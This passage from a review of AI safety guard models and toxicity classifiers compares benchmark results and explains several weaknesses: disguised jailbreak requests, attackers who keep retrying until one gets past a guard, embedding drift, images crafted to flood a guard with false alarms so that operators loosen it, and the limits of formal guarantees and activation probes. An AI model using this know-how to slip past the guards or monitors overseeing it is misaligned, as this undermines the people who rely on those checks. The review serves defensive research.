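| GPT-5.2, asked to act as a guard | 89.5 | 64.4 | 99.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 74.1 | 76.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4 | 42.2 | 77.4 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 18.3 | 3.0 | 58.0 |

Each category has only 100 harmful prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. But GPT-5.2 was clearly better at spotting requests for dangerous help than at spotting hate. One likely reason is that most of the hateful prompts are statements rather than requests. GPT-5.2 received only a one-line instruction to say whether the prompt was harmful, and a chatbot developer and a forum moderator might well disagree about whether an ugly opinion counts as harmful.

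The strongest guard, Qwen3Guard, also did well on hate in Arabic. In *SalamahBench* (2026), it caught 38 of 42 hateful items, while Llama Guard 4, PolyGuard and a majority vote of the guards each caught fewer than one in five. But Qwen3Guard's accuracy in that category was only 78.3%, which implies that it also flagged about 22 of 78 harmless items.

None of this shows how well guards detect disguised hate speech. *BELLS-O* has a large test of disguised requests but leaves out hate speech because statements don't fit the disguises. For other harms, the detectors built specifically to catch such attacks reacted mostly to the disguise. The one with the highest detection rate caught 95.3% of attacks but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests in similar disguises. General-purpose language models were much better at telling attacks from harmless requests. However, 17 of the 19 systems caught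 less than half of the attacks that used one particular kind of disguise.

### Attackers who adapt to the guard

Most of these tests use a fixed list of attacks, whereas an attacker can keep trying until one works. Suppose a guard blocks 95% of the attacks on a list. If an attacker makes 50 attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

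A real attacker will often do better still, because each attempt reveals something about what the guard blocks.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) summarises how researchers learned to test defences for image classifiers. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that a family of defences had looked robust only because their tests were flawed. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues made it a requirement to design attacks for the specific defence being tested. Researchers have recently begun applying the same rule to defences for language models.

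Results on one unseen attack can also be a poor guide to the next. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tested a guard model on three kinds of attack that were not in its training data. The model caught all 60 examples of the first kind, all 100 of the second and none of the 60 of the third. Lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 caught the third kind too, but the need for a lower threshold was clear only from testing on those attacks, and a threshold that low will usually flag more harmless messages.

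Testing on newly discovered attacks is more realistic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) took test messages for six new threats from a live service and kept them separate from the examples used to update the guard. This measures how well a guard can be updated to handle new attacks from its users, though attackers may change their methods once the updated guard blocks them.

### Classifiers built on another model's embeddings

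A classifier can also fail when nobody is attacking it. To save computation, some developers train a small classifier on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model computes to represent texts. If they later update the language model, the same text gets different numbers, but the classifier was trained on the old ones.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such a change, called embedding drift. They took 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news sites, half of them toxic. Two versions of the language model Qwen turned the comments into embeddings of 896 or 1,024 numbers, scaled to a length of 1. A simple classifier then calculated

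probability of toxicity = σ(w · z + b)

The classifier uses the same formula as Anthropic's probe, with the embedding z in place of the activations. Its AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90. The researchers then kept the classifier fixed and changed the test embeddings by adding random noise, moving them all in one direction, or rotating them.

With noise of size 0.01 or less, the AUC fell by less than 5%. With noise of size 0.028, the AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. Yet average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong classifications had a confidence above 0.8. When the classifier's confidence was 90%, it was right 56% of the time.

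Confidence stayed high because it depends on how far w · z + b is from zero, and noise can push the value far past zero to the other side. Suppose a toxic comment has a value of 2, which means an 88% probability of toxicity. If noise subtracts 4, the value becomes −2, and the classifier is now 88% confident that the comment is harmless. An operator who watched only average confidence could easily miss the failure.

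The simulated shift was probably much larger than Sahoo and colleagues report. They say that noise of size 0.02 turns an embedding by about 1 degree, but their formula adds noise of that size to each of the embedding's 896 numbers. The total length of the noise is therefore about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, which would turn an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees.

The paper also reports a collapse when every embedding moves by the same small amount, which is hard to reconcile with the formulas. Such a shift raises or lowers all the scores almost equally, so it should barely affect the AUC, which depends only on their order. The researchers warn that real updates may differ from their simulation, so the exact point of failure shouldn't be taken as a general rule.

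They also conclude that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxicity harder to classify. But the untuned model they tested had 0.6 billion parameters and the tuned one had 4 billion, so size could explain the difference in performance.

Retraining the classifier whenever the underlying model changes, and checking it on labelled messages, is sound advice regardless. Running the same labelled test set through each new version would be enough to detect a collapse like this one. The same advice applies to probes like Anthropic's.

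### Making a guard flag harmless content

Attackers may also want a guard to block harmless content. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made small changes to ordinary photographs so that guards for images and text would flag them as unsafe. The four guards they tested flagged at most 0.4% of the original requests, but between 70% and 86% after the changes, even though the attacker didn't know what users would ask about the pictures. The researchers could also usually choose which category the guard wrongly assigned, such as violence or sexual content.

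An attacker could post such images publicly and wait for people to use them. Suppose the guard on an image service normally flags one harmless request in 1,000. If one request in 100 included such an image, and the guard flagged 80% of those, it would raise about nine times as many false alarms. The service would refuse more harmless requests, and some users might lose their accounts if it counts violations. The operator might then loosen the filter or switch it off, which would let through the content it was meant to stop.

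The attack had two important limits. The attacker needed full access to the guard's internals, which is realistic for openly released guards but not for one that a company keeps private. Also, images made for one guard fooled the others less than 4% of the time. Standard image processing, such as compression or blurring, defended against the attack only a little, reducing its success rate on one guard from 78% to between 61% and 71%.

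Text classifiers have the same weakness, as Zhu and colleagues found when they altered harmless comments.

### Mathematical guarantees over a region

Testing cannot cover every possible message, so some researchers have tried to prove that a classifier will catch every message in a given set. This set is harder to define for text than for images. For an image, it can be every picture whose pixels differ from the original by at most a small amount. For text, the number of changed words is a poor guide to meaning, since changing one word can reverse it and a complete rewrite can preserve it.

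Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, therefore define the set inside the classifier. They ran 10,000 toxic statements from ToxiGen through it and recorded the list of numbers, x, that the last layer produces for each one. They then drew a box around these points, with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each number. The classifier's last step is σ(w · x + b), which always rises with w · x + b, so the lowest score anywhere in the box comes from

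lowest value = b + Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ)

In a two-dimensional example, the first number in the box runs from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1. If the weights are 2 and −1 and b is 0, the lowest value is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73. The classifier is therefore certain to flag every point in the box if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.8.

For classifiers built from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, every box contained points that the classifier would pass. These points may not correspond to any sentence, because a box contains a lot of empty space. But the classifiers also missed some of the original toxic statements, giving them scores between 0.002 and 0.070, so any box that included one of those statements was bound to fail. An ordinary test would have revealed the same errors.

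The second method replaces the box with one or more bell-shaped clouds fitted to the points and calculates how much of the cloud lies above the threshold. For a single cloud, w · x + b has a mean m and a standard deviation s, and

share flagged = 1 − Φ((ln(τ / (1 − τ)) − m) / s)

where τ is the threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With several clouds, the shares are combined in proportion to their weights. The researchers tried a threshold that balanced the two kinds of error and a stricter one that caught every toxic message in a small test:

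| Classifier | AUC on ordinary test | Share flagged, balanced threshold | Share flagged, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.82 | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 80% | 80% |
| BERT | 0.96 | 55% | 100% |

BERT reached 100%, but at that threshold it flagged 59 of 100 harmless messages. The Llama classifier caught all 100 toxic test messages and flagged only three harmless ones, yet it got a lower guaranteed share than GPT-2, which missed 15 toxic messages at its balanced threshold. The figures therefore seem to depend as much on how well the clouds fit the data as on how good the classifier is.

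Even a successful proof would cover only the classifier's final step. It would not rule out paraphrases of toxic statements that fall outside the region, which are what an attacker looks for. One box-shaped region for the Llama classifier contained only 23% of the toxic statements held back for testing. A region also leaves out any kind of harm missing from the original statements, and nobody can translate a point in it back into text to see what it means.

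### Reading a model's internal activations

Like Anthropic's probe, some other proposed detectors read the chatbot's own activations. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, describe a detector called HERALD, which follows a request through all the chatbot's layers. For each layer l, it calculates

pₗ = cos(hₗ, vₗ)

where hₗ is the list of activations at the last token, and vₗ is the direction that best separates harmful from harmless training prompts at that layer. The value typically rises from layer to layer for harmful requests and stays fairly flat for harmless ones. HERALD summarises the curve in seven numbers, such as its final height and the layer where it starts to rise, and a tiny network classifies them. For a typical chatbot, it needs 262 kilobytes of memory, compared with about 14 gigabytes for a separate guard with 7 billion parameters.

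The researchers trained HERALD on WildGuard's data and tried it with four chatbots. The scores are F1, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes:

| Test | HERALD with its best chatbot | HERALD with the other three | Best of four separate guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight tests | 89.3 | 84.7–86.3 | 87.8 |
| WildJailbreak | 98.4 | 92.1–95.8 | 96.9 |
| ToxicChat | 74.6 | 62.7–64.9 | 78.9 |
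| OpenAI's moderation set | 73.1 | 68.4–70.3 | 81.5 |

Mohammad and Bayazıt write that HERALD beats every guard on jailbreaks with all four chatbots, but their figures show this for only one. WildJailbreak is also a favourable test, because its disguises, like those in WildGuard's training data, come from users' tactics. HERALD did worst on the two tests closest to ordinary moderation, perhaps because insults and stereotypes vary more than requests for dangerous help. Adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of each prompt lowered its F1 with one chatbot from 86.3 to 81.5. The researchers didn't test an attacker who knows how the detector works.

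Other activation-based detectors did badly in an independent test by Mishra and colleagues, which covered 38 versions on 15 language models but did not include HERALD. The published detector Latent Guard was almost perfect on familiar prompts, but its median AUC on the reworded set was 0.62. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs scored 0.75 after training on more examples, while training Latent Guard on the same number barely helped. The best simple probes reached 0.81, about the same as Llama Guard 3 and classifiers based on ordinary sentence embeddings. The probes' one consistent advantage over a simple embedding classifier was in recognising harmful requests wrapped in a persuasive argument.

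Latent Guard's results also depended on which point in the prompt it tested. At the end of the user's request, it caught 23% of the harmful reworded prompts, fewer than the 32% that the chatbots refused on their own. Just before the reply began, it caught 44% with the same number of false alarms, but its score there closely followed whether the chatbot refused. An attack that gets the chatbot to comply will therefore probably lower the detector's score too.
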